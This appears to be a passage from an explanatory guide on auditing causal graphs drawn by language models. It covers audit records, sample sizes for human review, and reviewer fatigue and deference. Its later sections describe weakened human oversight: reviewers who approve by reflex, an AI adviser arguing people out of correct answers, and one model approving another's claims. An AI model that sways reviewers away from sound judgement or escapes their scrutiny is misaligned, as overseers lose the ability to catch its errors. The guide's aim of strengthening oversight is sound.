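| Prompt and model version | GPT-5-mini, exact version and full prompt saved, 2 November 2026; the arrow appeared in four of five runs |
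| Test result | Partial correlation of 0.29 between exercise and mood given sleep, in a survey of 500 people; without this arrow it should be zero |
| Objections | Free time may affect both; errors in the sleep scores could give the same result |
| Decision | Undecided; show as a dotted line and don't use it to advise patients |
| Reason | No trial has measured mood before participants slept |
| Reviewer | A sleep specialist who did not build the graph |

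The source field should record who proposed the arrow separately from any evidence found later. The record should also include the model's written reasoning, but as an explanation to check, because the answer may not have depended on it.

An audit should record the full prompt because a small change in the question can change the answer, as it did for Llama-3.3-70B in Kumar and colleagues' tests. Without the prompt, reviewers can't tell whether a new model's answer differs from the old one's because the model changed or because the question did.

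Reviewers need to be able to answer "undecided" or "outside my field". *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* gives the example of a lung specialist who knows how smoking causes disease but not how travel affects the risk of tuberculosis. If the form offers only yes and no, the specialist's guess about travel will look as reliable as their judgement about smoking. In the paper's survey of 20 people, some gave nearly every answer with high confidence, while others' confidence varied from question to question.

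The record should include rejected arrows and pairs with no arrow. Otherwise a later reviewer can't tell whether anyone considered them. When the annotators at the hospital rejected the model's claim that a policy would directly affect an event, they had to add a few words explaining why. Reasons for accepting an arrow are useful too, because they show which arrows to reconsider if a journal retracts a paper or a new trial contradicts it.

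Software can fill in most of the fields. It can save prompts, count runs, look for loops, find quotations and run statistical tests. A person has to judge whether free time is a serious objection, whether a survey of students applies to older patients, and whether the evidence is strong enough to act on.

### How many arrows does a person have to check?

Twenty variables make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. At two minutes per pair, a reviewer would need more than six hours to check them all. If the model has drawn 40 arrows, checking only those takes 80 minutes but leaves the 150 pairs with no arrow unchecked.

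For a large collection of arrows, a random sample is enough to limit the error rate. If 5% of the arrows are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* arrows contains no error is

0.95^*n*

For *n* = 59, this is about 4.8%. A reviewer who checks 59 randomly chosen arrows and finds no error can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the arrows are wrong. The hospital's 1,531 graphs contain about 32,000 arrows, so checking only 59 would save a lot of work. Each arrow checked should come from a different patient, because one misreading of a patient's notes can cause several errors in the same graph.

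A reviewer who wants to allow for one error needs a larger sample of 93 arrows, which gives the same assurance if at most one is wrong. The reviewer should choose the sample size beforehand, because adding arrows after finding an error makes the result look better than it is.

A reviewer who reads only the displayed arrows will never find the missing ones, so those need a separate sample. For the 150 pairs with no arrow, a sample of 46 rather than 59 is enough, because it is a large part of the total. The reviewer would then check 86 pairs in all, which takes just under three hours.

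Even a perfect result could leave seven arrows missing, since seven is fewer than 5% of 150 pairs. That is a lot for a graph with 40 arrows. If the question is how exercise affects mood, the reviewer should first check every pair that includes either variable. There are only 37, and they include any variable on the list that directly affects both exercise and mood.

No sample of pairs can reveal a variable that isn't on the list. Finding missing variables takes open questions, such as those Rodrigues and colleagues asked in their workshop. A second model can also suggest missing variables. In *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, the second model confirmed ten of the first model's 12 links on sleep and health, and listed depression, flexible working hours and income as possible confounders missing from the data.

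### Tired and deferential reviewers

The sample sizes are right only if reviewers notice every error in the sample, which is unlikely. *C²DLM* (2025) describes two people with science or engineering degrees who checked the same 311 lists of causes written by a model. Both could look things up online. One judged 3 of the lists to be wrong, and the other judged 11 to be wrong.

Long reviews probably make this worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests for approval wear people down until they approve by reflex, and how people who trust automated output stop forming their own view of the task. It warns that both problems can go unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly fails.

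People's own accounts are similar. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants described checking AI output less carefully when they were short of time or the stakes seemed low. One cared only whether the final result worked, not about the steps. Some lapses went unnoticed at the time. These recollections don't measure how many errors people missed, but they suggest a particular danger for causal claims. A crash may alert a programmer who skipped the details to a mistake, but a reviewer gets no such warning when a graph has a false arrow from exercise to mood.

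An audit log can't show that a reviewer was paying attention. *Looks Fine to Me* found no single behaviour that reliably indicated good or bad oversight, and people could keep prompting and approving without thinking about the content. A record of 190 approvals may show only that someone clicked approve 190 times. Zheng and colleagues' fifth criterion is also weaker because a user can approve an agent's suggestion without considering it.

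*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists several remedies. Organisations can track whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time, move people between tasks, re-examine past decisions, and choose reviewers who have the right expertise and don't benefit from approving the output. The five reviewers in the hospital study had the right expertise, but all of them had also co-written the study's paper.

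A falling rate of disagreement is hard to interpret, because the later arrows may simply be better. Showing the arrows in random order makes that less likely. A more direct check is to plant some arrows that are known to be false and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches a share *s* of them, the required sample is the smallest *n* for which

(1 − 0.05 × *s*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

| Share of errors caught | Arrows to check without finding an error |
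|---|---|
| 100% | 59 |
| 80% | 74 |
| 50% | 119 |

Errors planted to test reviewers need to resemble the model's real ones. A reviewer who spots an obviously wrong arrow, such as one from mood to age, may still miss an indirect effect shown as a direct one. The same test works for omissions if someone removes a few well-established arrows.

Another approach is to give tired people less to do. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that divides tasks between a person and an AI according to each task's difficulty and how much the person has already done. When the person is very tired, even hard tasks go to the AI. The paper's tests used simulated fatigue, not measurements from real reviewers. If the task were to review causal claims, this approach could leave one model to approve another model's claims, so it would be safer for a tired reviewer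 to stop and continue the next day.

Deference can affect even an attentive reviewer. In the 2025 experiment on COVID-19 claims, only about half the people who began with the right answer kept it after a single AI adviser argued against it. One precaution is to ask for the reviewer's opinion first. Vossler and colleagues had four clinicians, two of them not authors, rank three policies before seeing the estimates. Two gave the same order as the method, and the other two put a different policy first. For an arrow, the reviewer would see only the names "exercise" and "mood", write down whether one directly affects the other, and then open the model's answer. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for the few arrows that could change the decision.
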